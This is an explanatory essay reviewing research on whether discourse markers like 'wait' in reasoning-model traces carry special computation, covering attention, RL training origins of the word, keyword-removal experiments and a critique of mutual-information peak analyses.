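# Do Words Like "Wait" and "Therefore" Do Special Work in AI Reasoning?

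## Reasoning traces, discourse markers and token positions

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working, called a trace, before it answers. Traces are full of small words such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "so" and "therefore". Linguists call many of these words discourse markers, meaning words that organise a text but add little content to it. Researchers disagree about whether the markers do anything more in a reasoning model. Some have found unusual amounts of information about the answer near the markers, or large effects on the text that follows. Others have stopped models from writing them and found that accuracy stayed about as high. They disagree partly because their experiments measure different things, at slightly different places in the text.

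A real trace helps here. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open reasoning model, how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and its initial zero does not count. These are the main steps of the trace, with the number of each sentence:

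- 8: "5 digits would be 5×4=20 bits."
- 9: "Wait, is that always the case?"
- 10 and 11: the model answers that it thinks so, and repeats 20 bits.
- 12: "But wait, I should make sure that this is correct", perhaps by converting the number or looking for a leading zero.
- 13: "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value" in decimal.
- 41: the decimal value, 419,430, needs 19 bits.
- 42: "Wait, but earlier I thought it would be 20 bits".
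- 66: "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted."

After the first "Wait," the model went straight back to the wrong answer, so that word does not account for the correction. Bogdan and colleagues also had the model continue the trace 100 times from each sentence, a method known as resampling, and counted how often it reached the right answer. The share of right answers fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, which does not contain "wait."

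### How a model writes a trace

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat "Wait,", "Wait" and "wait" differently, so Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted markers in the plain text rather than by token.

Every token occupies one position. The model turns the token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, 48 in the model above. A position's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from other positions, then transforms the result at each position separately.

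Attention works as follows. Position $t$ computes a query vector $q_t$. Every position $j$ up to and including $t$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The weight that $t$ puts on $j$ is

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. What comes back to position $t$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{t,j} v_j$. The weights add up to one, so more attention to one position means less for the rest. A layer runs many such operations side by side, called attention heads, and the 14-billion-parameter model has 1,920 of them in total. A position can look back but never ahead. Its hidden state can hold information about later text only so far as the model can predict that text from what is already there.

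At the top of the stack, a component called the output head gives each token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$. The model converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Then it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, usually after adjusting them to favour the likelier tokens. That token becomes the input at the next position, and the process repeats.

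Each step receives the token drawn at the previous step and the keys and values from all earlier positions, but not the probabilities used to draw the token. If "Wait" had a 30% chance and "So" a 60% chance, and "Wait" was drawn, the next position receives the same token as it would have if "Wait" had a 99% chance. It can still attend to the position that computed the probabilities, and may recover some information about them that way.

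### What counts as a marker

Fraser (1999), in *What are discourse markers?*, defines discourse markers fairly strictly as expressions, mostly conjunctions, adverbs and prepositional phrases, that signal how the segment they introduce relates to an earlier one. In "We left late. However, we arrived home on time", the word "however" signals that the second sentence contrasts with the first. Fraser calls this kind of meaning procedural because it is an instruction for interpreting a segment, whereas a word like "boy" names a kind of thing. The two segments need not be adjacent. In the trace above, "Wait, but earlier" at sentence 42 refers back about thirty sentences.

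"So", "but" and "therefore" easily meet this standard. "Hmm" does not, since Fraser excludes pause markers such as "Hum" and "Ahh", as well as interjections such as "Oh!". "Wait" is harder to classify. It is an imperative verb and belongs to none of Fraser's three word classes, but in a trace it plainly refers back to what came before. It is most like "look" and "listen", which the linguist Deborah Schiffrin suggested as possible markers in a broader account that Fraser reviews.

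Fraser also observes that a writer can usually delete a marker without changing the content of either segment, though the reader loses a clue to how they fit together. This observation concerns finished text, where the second segment is already written. When a model has just written "Wait" in a trace, it has yet to write the second segment, and the marker is part of the input it will use to write it. The observation therefore doesn't show that markers matter little in a trace.

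Researchers studying reasoning models define discourse markers loosely and tend to choose them using statistics instead of grammar. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) looked at the first token after each paragraph break and kept those whose average probability differed between correct and incorrect traces. Their list includes "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively", but also "I", "The" and "In". In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) chose words that often open reflective sentences and are more common in reflective responses than in others. Their list has 35 entries, including "I", "we", "Let", "Using" and "Case". Kou and colleagues have a narrower focus and mostly track the word "wait".

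A finding about one of these lists may not apply to another, especially when an experiment bans every word on the list. Banning "I" and "we" stops a model from writing first-person sentences in the ordinary way, while banning "hmm" barely restricts its English.

### The word and the act of reflection

"Wait" often introduces a check or a change of course, so it is easy to mistake a count of the word for a count of the checks. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) took traces from a small reasoning model on competition mathematics and had a second model classify each step as a statement, summary, reflection or divergence. Steps that opened with "Wait" were consistently classified as reflection, while those that opened with "Then" were mostly statements.

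Still, verification and revision sometimes occur without these words, and vice versa. When Yu and colleagues blocked every word on their list, the models could still verify and revise their work using other words. Sentence 4 of the 20-bit trace, "Let me check that," is a small example. Conversely, Kou and colleagues quote a model that writes "Wait, 2 is 2/1." late in training, when "Wait" also introduces restatements of values that were already correct.

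The word also doesn't show that the answer is still open. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) divides traces from three models at the point where the model settles on its answer, and finds "wait" and "but" among the most frequent sentence openings both before and after it. Hwang and colleagues instead divide traces where the probability of the correct answer rises most sharply. They call a "wait" before the jump "rethink" and a "wait" after it "recall". These labels depend only on which side of the jump the word falls, so they don't establish two kinds of mental act. Sentence 9 of the 20-bit trace would count as a "rethink" even though it led to nothing.

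### Three places where work could happen

In the trace, "20 bits." is followed by "Wait". If we assume for simplicity that the full stop and "Wait" are single tokens, any useful computation could take place at the full stop, at the marker "Wait", or in the words after it.

| Place | Input | What the model does there |
|---|---|---|
| Emitting position | the full stop after "20 bits" | computes the probabilities from which it draws "Wait" |
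| Marker position | "Wait" | predicts the next token, and leaves keys and values that later positions can read |
| Following sentence | "is that always the case?" | writes the check, one token at a time |

The first two are easy to confuse, because "the hidden state at 'Wait'" could mean either. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, looked for hidden states with unusually high mutual information with the correct answer, meaning that knowing the state removes a lot of uncertainty about the answer. They passed these states through the output head, which converts a hidden state into a prediction of the next token, and mostly got words like "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". So these states come from emitting positions, where the model was about to write such a word or at least gave it a relatively high probability. The result does not concern what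 happens after the model receives "Wait" as input.

The probabilities that Hwang and colleagues collected also come from the emitting position. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of "Wait" right after a paragraph break was 15.4% in traces that ended correctly and 25.75% in those that did not. Hard problems alone would produce this correlation if they cause both more errors and more "waits".

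Ling and colleagues use the emitting position and the marker position separately. Their system pauses at each paragraph break and scores a handful of candidate words, including "Wait", "So" and "Then". One small predictor reads the hidden state at the break, before the system adds a candidate, and estimates which word a stronger model would choose. A second predictor reads the hidden state after the system adds one, and estimates how much of the solution is complete. This estimate tends to drop after "Wait" or "Hmm", whereas "Therefore" signals that the solution is nearly complete. At a given break, all the candidates follow the same text, so any difference between their scores on the second predictor must come from the marker as input. The marker position therefore holds information that the emitting position does not, though this alone does not show that the model uses it.

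The marker position has little to do on its own account. Its immediate task is to predict the next token, which is usually a comma: in the base version of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Kou and colleagues found that 88.9% of occurrences took the form "Wait,". Whatever else the model computes there can affect the answer only if later positions attend to it and use what they find. (Some positions, known as attention sinks, draw a great deal of attention while passing on little content.)

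The following sentence, sentence 12 of the trace, allows far more computation. It has about thirty words, and each of its tokens passes through all 48 layers. When an experiment shows that a sentence containing "wait" matters, the effect could come from any token in that sentence.

### What "site of computation" can mean

People who describe a marker as a site of computation may have any of these claims in mind:

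1. Information can be read there: a simple classifier, or the output head, recovers something about the answer from the hidden state.
2. The text can branch there: several next tokens have a real chance, and they lead to different continuations.
3. Later positions attend there.
4. The answer changes if someone removes the marker, by deleting it from a finished trace or by preventing the model from writing it.
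5. The answer changes if someone adds a marker where the model would have written something else.

A hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't act on. Suppose a classifier could tell, from the hidden state at the full stop after "20 bits", that the answer was wrong. The information would be present, even though the model went on to confirm the wrong answer two sentences later.

No marker explains the branch at sentence 13. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model produced in its place when they resampled, and none opens with "Alternatively". One begins "Let me try converting the number to decimal" and led to the right answer. Another begins "Let me try converting the first few digits to binary" and led to a wrong one. Yu and colleagues count "Let" as a marker, but these two sentences share their first five words and do not differ until the choice of method.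 Five sentences are only an illustration, but they show how a sentence can be decisive even when its opening word is not.

Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For sentence 12, the effect peaked at sentence 43, where the model runs into the conflict between 19 and 20, and at sentence 66, where it explains the conflict. Later text clearly drew on sentence 12, even though the model's chances of a right answer were still falling when it wrote that sentence. Sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros, so that phrase is a likelier source of the link than the word "wait".

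Some attention heads concentrate on a few sentences. Across the 20 traces in the study, the attention a sentence drew from these heads also correlated only weakly with how much the sentence changed later text under resampling (a mean rank correlation of 0.22) and with the effect of blocking attention to it (a correlation of 0.19). The correlation with resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces.

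Removing a word and adding it can also have different effects. If "Wait," is cut from sentence 9, "is that always the case?" is still a question, and the model would presumably answer it in the same way. Adding the word where the model was not going to write it is a bigger disturbance. Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," at points where the work so far was correct and the model's own next sentence had continued it. In the last version of OLMo-3 from one reinforcement-learning run, 20.8% of continuations then revised the correct step, against 5.5% after a neutral "Next,". "Hold on," had about the same effect as "Wait,". An automated judge counted the revisions, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Only 0.3% of the revisions after "Wait," replaced a right value with a wrong one.

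## Where models get words like "wait"

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) describes a model that seems to have picked up the word "wait" on its own. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then applied reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. Researchers call this procedure zero-RL, and DeepSeek named the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

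For each question the model wrote 16 responses. Response $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ for a right answer in the right format, and from the rewards DeepSeek computed an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in responses with a negative one. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and the reward depends only on the answer. Each right response has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. "Wait" becomes more likely if it appears mostly in right responses, whether or not it helped the model reach the answer. But if the model never samples the word, this method can't directly make it more likely.

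Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, the model stopped its algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the original equation. According to Guo and colleagues, "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400. The total count of ten reflective words, including "but" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. They took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had led the model to develop reflection on its own.

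### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Other groups soon reported aha moments in smaller models. Liu, Chen and colleagues objected in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (February 2025) that the base models in these replications already showed reflection at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning. That left open whether the same was true of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the much larger model behind R1-Zero.

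A month later, the same group (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* quotes one response containing "Aha!" and another, about Pascal's triangle, containing "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." So the base model could produce both the behaviour and the word. It might have learned both from web pages in its training data, which, according to DeepSeek, included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

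These examples don't show how often the base model wrote "wait", though. Liu and colleagues left the word out of their keyword list because it gave too many false positives, and they counted a question as showing reflection if any one of eight responses did. Even the stricter list gave at least one false positive, a response that contained "check again" only because it described trying successive values of a variable. Their result is compatible with DeepSeek's observation that "wait" was rare at the start.

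They also give a reason to doubt the five- to sevenfold rise. It is a rise in raw counts, and the average correct response on the MATH problems grew eightfold, from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero. The two groups used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but the ten words may not make up a larger share of the text than before. Length can't explain the separate pattern for "wait", which stayed rare for thousands of steps while responses were already growing. Still, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, close to when the word spiked, and Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in length and accuracy to that change.

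### Counting "wait" in 120 models

Kou and colleagues studied the word itself, separately from the behaviour. They collected 120 released or final models and traced how each had been trained. They had the models solve problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and counted "wait" per 1,000 tokens. They treated a model as lacking the word if its rate was below 0.05, or once in 20,000 tokens. The table covers the models whose training is most relevant to where the word comes from.

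| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that has the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that has the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Base model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

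In the 18 zero-RL runs, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the runs ended with a "wait" rate below 0.05. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces used "wait" more often, and all but one reached a rate of 0.5. The exception mostly opens its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

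Kou and colleagues counted a released zero-RL model only if it reached at least half of its published accuracy in their tests and fewer than 20% of its responses hit the length limit. They added this rule after some models had scored far below their published results, so it might look chosen to suit their conclusion. The rule makes little difference, since 22 of 23 runs lack the word without it.

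The accuracy gains are a bigger worry. Qwen2.5-32B, the base of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, scores 10.8%, 35.8% or 50.4% in the study depending on the prompt and settings, so part of the gain comes from learning to answer in the expected format. That part can be large. Kou and colleagues report that Oat-Zero-7B rose from 35.8% to 79.8%, a gain of 44 points. Liu and colleagues, who trained the model, measured 69.0% before training, using the prompt that suits the base model best, and 80.0% after. The model still improved by 11 points without "wait".

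These models still used some discourse markers. In the three runs that Kou and colleagues trained themselves from Qwen2.5-Math, when a sentence opened with a revision marker, that marker was almost always "however".

The one exception is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After zero-RL, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." It kept using the word when Kou and colleagues changed the sampling settings. They suspect that the base already had a latent tendency to write "wait", because its developers had raised the share of reasoning and synthetic text late in pretraining, though nobody outside the developer knows whether that text included reasoning traces. In their own zero-RL run from the same base, the rate briefly reached 0.08 and then fell back to 0.03, while the General-Reasoner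 recipe on a 14-billion-parameter base ended at 0.04. The 4B base seems to be near a threshold where small differences in training affect whether the model comes to use the word regularly.

### What reinforcement learning does to a word the model already has

OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so we can see when the model began writing "wait" more often. Through pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a later stage on a more selective mix of data, the rate was 4.03. The mix included reasoning traces, added to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The checkpoints place the increase in mid-training, but we can't use them to tie it to particular documents. A panel of annotators judged only 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training to be reflective, so the model wasn't always reconsidering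 something when it wrote "wait".

Zero-RL then made the word more frequent. In OLMo-3's released run, called RL-Zero, the rate rose from 5.07 to 12.68 per 1,000 tokens, averaged over six rounds of sampling. The size of the increase depends heavily on the sampling method. At a lower temperature, which favours likelier tokens, the final model wrote the word 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit, so some of the count probably comes from responses stuck in a loop.

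How much the rate changes also depends on the training recipe. In MiMo-7B, another model whose base already used the word, it rose only from 4.95 to 6.62. When Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base with their own recipe for 400 steps, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas the released run had reached 1.58 times at the same step. Their recipe had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a version with a small penalty gave an inconclusive result.

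In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait," and this brought the word's rate to 7.52 per 1,000. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model never wrote "wait" in about 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

The word may have disappeared only because responses got shorter. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so training favoured short responses. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and looked only at responses that finished. The rate still fell from 7.45 to below 0.01, and they conclude that training penalised the word itself. That is probably right, but about 23% of responses still hit the higher limit at the start of training, so the change reduced the pressure towards short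 responses but did not remove it.

A companion run shows that "Wait," disappeared partly because the model had only recently learned to use it. When the planted opener was the neutral "Next,", reinforcement learning removed most of that too, leaving about 12% of the original rate, though "Wait," disappeared more completely. A few hundred artificial traces also instill a word much less deeply than OLMo-3's mid-training does, which may be why "Wait" survived in OLMo-3 but not here.

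### Training on traces without the keywords

If models get these words from training traces, researchers can remove the words from the traces and see what a model still learns. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, on 4,618 correct traces from a reasoning model. Training on the intact traces raised the average number of reasoning keywords per response on MATH-500 from 0.00 to 41.75. They then had another model find keywords such as "wait", "but" and "let me think again", and removed some or all of them before training. In other versions, they kept the keywords but changed the order or content of the reasoning steps. The accuracies below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

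| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Intact | 66.3% |
| 20% of keywords removed | 62.3% |
| 50% of keywords removed | 65.9% |
| All keywords removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Removing every keyword lowered the model's score by 3.3 points, about a third of what it had gained from intact traces. I would not read much into the exact figure, because removing 20% of the keywords lowered the score more than removing 50%, which I can only explain as noise. Half of the 3.3 points comes from AIME, where the difference is two problems out of 30. The true drop could be close to zero or a few points larger than 3.3.

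Shuffling the steps eliminated the whole gain, even though the traces kept all their words. The model trained on shuffled traces had learned the words but not the skill, and more than 92% of its responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The model trained on keyword-free traces probably learned to reason without picking up the words. Li and colleagues focus on its accuracy, but in a similar test Kou and colleagues deleted "wait" from their planted traces, and the models they fine-tuned on those traces wrote it at most 0.03 times per 1,000 tokens.

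### What a missing "wait" implies

Both lines of evidence support the claim that a model can learn to reason without the word "wait". They don't show that the word does nothing in models that do use it. A model whose training included thousands of checks introduced by "Wait," may have come to rely on the word to start one. In OLMo-3's RL-Zero run, "wait" follows planted errors more often than correct steps, so its placement is at least not random. Testing whether such a model depends on the word requires preventing that model from using it.

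Models that don't write "wait" may still reflect. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, applied a zero-RL recipe called DAPO to Qwen2.5-32B and saw the model pause to correct its own early errors. The team also saw "Oops moments", where the model had the right result but abandoned it after reflecting. When Kou and colleagues tested a released model with the same base and recipe, it wrote "wait" less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens. Zeng, Huang and colleagues reported self-reflection after a few steps of zero-RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a later model from the same group and base never wrote "wait" in the samples that Kou and colleagues collected. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions another replication, by Xie and colleagues, in which the model corrected itself without the "Wait, wait" phrasing. Some of the mechanism for reflection may exist before a model starts writing "wait", since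 base models appear to contain internal directions that reasoning models later reuse for backtracking.

Reflection also doesn't guarantee a better answer. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses per question from R1-Zero and compared those with reflection to those without. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection may still help, because a model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is already going badly.

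The reinforcement learning runs in Kou and colleagues' study cover models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with rewards for right answers to math problems in English. Most of the runs they compare happened only once, and the models differ in data and training recipe as well as in whether they produced "wait" before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base is far larger, with 671 billion parameters. It produced "wait" at least occasionally before reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero used it heavily by the end, which looks more like General-Reasoner than the other 17 runs. Nobody can tell whether R1-Zero is a second exception or just kept using a word that was already common, because there is no rate for the base model.

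## Information about the answer at the point where a marker is written

Something unusual could be happening inside a model when it is about to write "wait", whether or not it needs the word. The best-known evidence is from *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, June 2025), which measured how closely the hidden state at each step of a trace relates to the correct answer. The measure was low and steady at most steps but jumped at a few, where the model was often about to write "So", "Hmm" or "Wait".

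### From hidden states to peaks

Qian and colleagues had six open reasoning models solve 100 problems from the MATH training set. They counted each token as one step. At step $t$ they recorded the last-layer hidden state $h_t$, which the model computes from the question and the tokens before $t$ and uses to choose token $t$. They also gave the model the correct answer as text and recorded a hidden state $h_y$ for it. According to the final version of the paper, this "answer" is a full worked solution, including the result. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), who reused the code in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, describe $h_y$ as the state at the answer's last token.

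The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the two states. For variables with a limited number of values, the formula is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

One bit of mutual information is enough to narrow four equally likely answers down to two. It is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries, so Qian and colleagues used a stand-in, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It starts from $n$ paired observations $(x_i, y_i)$ and a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are:

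$$k(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The scores for all pairs of $x$'s go into a table $K_X$, and those for the $y$'s into a table $K_Y$. Then

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(K_X H K_Y H)$$

where $H$ is a matrix that subtracts averages and tr adds up the diagonal. The result is high when observations with similar $x$'s also tend to have similar $y$'s.

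This gives one number $m_t$ for each step. A step counts as a peak if

$$m_t > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the values in the same trace. If the middle half of the values lies between 1.0 and 1.4, for example, a peak is any value above 2.0.

### How common and how high the peaks are

The table compares five of the reasoning models with the models DeepSeek trained them from. Height is the average distance between a peak and the trace's median, in units of $Q_3 - Q_1$.

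| Reasoning model | Steps that are peaks | Height in the original model | Height in the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.51% | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3.59% | 2.65 | 3.08 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.12% | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.80% | 3.36 | 4.52 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3.24% | 2.43 | 3.29 |

In the sixth model, QwQ-32B, 1.10% of steps were peaks.

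These rates don't show that the peaks are special, because an outlier rule finds outliers in almost any data. The threshold would be exceeded by 0.35% of random values from a bell curve and 4.8% from an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail. The rates for all six models fall between those figures.

The original models have peaks too, though lower ones. The difference is fairly large in the two Llama models and slight in the 7B and 32B Qwen models, where Qian and colleagues give no margin of error. The biggest change in the 32B model was in the overall level, which rose from an average of 1.77 to 4.04, while the relative height of the peaks barely changed. If the measure does track information about the answer, training added it throughout the trace and not mainly at the peaks. The pattern was similar outside mathematics. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and medical exam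 questions (MedQA), peaks in the two reasoning models that Qian and colleagues tested were 6% to 16% higher than in the originals.

The traces were also suspiciously short. Their average length was between 490 and 512 tokens for every model, and exactly 512.00 for the 70B model over 100 problems. This strongly suggests that generation stopped at 512 tokens, a limit the paper doesn't mention. If so, the limit cut off nearly every trace, many of them probably before the model had reached an answer. The peaks would then come mostly from the early part of the reasoning, and we could learn little from them about the later part, where a model is more likely to catch a mistake.

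### The words at the peaks

Qian and colleagues matched words to the peaks by passing each peak state through the output head and taking the most probable next token. A peak that decodes to "Wait" is therefore at the position where the model predicts the word, before it has processed the word as input.

Qian and colleagues measured the last layer's output, $h_t$. Later positions never read it, because each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below. It goes only to the output head, so any information it holds about the answer can affect the rest of the trace only through the single token it selects. Lower layers at the same position may hold similar information that later positions can read, but Qian and colleagues didn't measure them. Kim and colleagues argue that a model's doubts have no effect on later text until the model writes them down. That is true of the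 last layer's output, but too strong as a claim about the whole model.

The decoded tokens include many markers, but also many other tokens. "So", "Let", "Hmm", "The" and "Okay" were frequent in four of the DeepSeek models. In the 7B model, the frequent tokens were "So", "The", "Let", "To", "and" and "Since", and in QwQ-32B they were "To", "the", "we" and "Let". Qian and colleagues had to remove punctuation and single characters before using the words in a later experiment. On the medical questions, the peaks also included "Admin", "Perform", "She" and "He". "Admin" is probably the start of "Administer", which, like "Perform", could easily begin a recommended treatment, so peaks at these two tokens may have more to do with the answer than a peak at "So" does.

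Qian and colleagues report how often the most common tokens appear at peaks, but not how often they appear in the rest of the trace. "So" and "The" are common everywhere, which could explain why they are common at peaks. To show that markers are special, one would need to know what share of all uses of "So" occurs at peaks and whether that share is higher than for other words.

### What the error bounds imply

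Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with two theorems. Let $y$ be the correct answer, $H(y)$ the uncertainty about it beforehand, $|\mathcal{Y}|$ the number of possible answers and $p_e$ the probability that the model answers wrongly. Let $S$ be the total information about $y$ in all the hidden states together:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(y; h_t \mid h_1,\dots,h_{t-1})$$

Each term in the sum is the information that state $h_t$ adds to what the earlier states already provide. The first theorem, an application of a standard result called Fano's inequality, gives a lower bound:

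$$p_e \ge \frac{H(y) - S - H_b(p_e)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{Y}|-1)}$$

where $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The second gives an upper bound:

$$p_e \le \frac{H(y) - S}{2}$$

Suppose there are four equally likely answers, so that $H(y)$ is 2 bits, and the hidden states supply 1.5 bits, leaving half a bit of uncertainty. The upper bound on the error is half of that, or 25%. The lower bound is about 7%, because $p_e$ must satisfy $1.585\,p_e + H_b(p_e) \ge 0.5$. More information would lower both bounds.

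The bounds depend only on the total information a trace gains about the answer. They are the same whether a trace gains 1.5 bits in three jumps of half a bit or in 500 steps of 0.003 bits, so they give no reason to think that peaks matter more than small, steady gains.

Adding up the measured peaks doesn't give the total either, because Qian and colleagues measured each state separately, without subtracting what earlier states had already supplied. For example, two peaks might each carry 1 bit by ruling out the same two of four answers. Their sum would be 2 bits, enough to identify the answer, but together they supply only 1 bit, and the error could be anywhere from 19% to 50%. *IAPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason in fewer tokens, uses a quantity closer to the one in the theorems, scoring each token by the information it adds about the final answer, given the question and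 all earlier tokens. In their final version, Qian and colleagues say more cautiously that, for a fixed trace length, peaks "may" raise the total, which has an upper limit in any case.

The upper bound also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its hidden states, meaning that it predicts whichever answer is most probable given all of them. A real model may not use all the information in its hidden states, so in the example above it could be wrong more than 25% of the time.

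Using mutual information to explain reasoning has a more basic problem. The correct answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so if the first hidden state is different for every question, it already contains all the possible mutual information with the answer, even when the model cannot solve the problem. Every later term in the sum is then zero, so the trace adds nothing. Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could work out from a state, but a reasoning model writes a trace because its computing power is limited. Kim and colleagues' theory avoids this problem by using the probabilities that the model itself would assign to each answer, which can change as it works.

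### What the measure may be picking up

The plotted values probably do not estimate mutual information, which describes a relation across many cases. Within a single trace, the question and its correct answer are fixed, so there is no uncertainty about the answer to reduce.

HSIC has the same requirement, since it compares $n$ pairs of observations and one step of one trace supplies only one pair of vectors. Qian and colleagues don't explain what they use as observations. Kim and colleagues ran the measure on a single problem, so the observations probably don't come from different problems. They may be the individual entries of the two vectors. If so, the measure shows whether $h_t$ and $h_y$ have similar patterns of entries, which is closer to a similarity score than to an amount of information.

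The published formula also can't have produced the reported averages, which go up to 4.04. With this kernel, it never gives a value above 1, because the centred tables $HK_XH$ and $HK_YH$ each have a trace of at most $n-1$. The code must use some other version of HSIC, perhaps a normalised one.

If the measure is a kind of similarity score, there is a mundane explanation for many of the peaks. A worked solution normally ends with the end of a sentence, so $h_y$ is a state in which the model is about to begin something new. The states that produce "So", "Let" and "Wait" mostly come at the ends of sentences too, so the two kinds of state could look alike whatever the problem. Replacing $h_y$ with the state for the solution to a different problem, and seeing whether the peaks remain, would test this. Qian and colleagues don't report such a test. Training a classifier to predict the answer from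 the state would be a more direct approach.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) applied the same HSIC implementation and outlier rule to three of the same models. They used 200 problems in each of four areas: grade-school mathematics, programming, logic and common sense.

How often peaks appeared depended heavily on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 50, the 7B model had at least one peak on 62.5% of the mathematics problems and on none of the logic problems. With a bandwidth of 200, those shares rose to 94% and 60.5%. Both bandwidths are within the range of 50 to 400 that Qian and colleagues searched.

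The bandwidth also affected which tokens appeared at the peaks. On logic and common-sense problems, the widest bandwidths produced peaks at words such as "So", "The" and "I". On mathematics, the most common peak tokens in the 7B model were punctuation, whitespace or digits at all five bandwidths, but the 14B model's peaks included "So", "Let" and "Okay".

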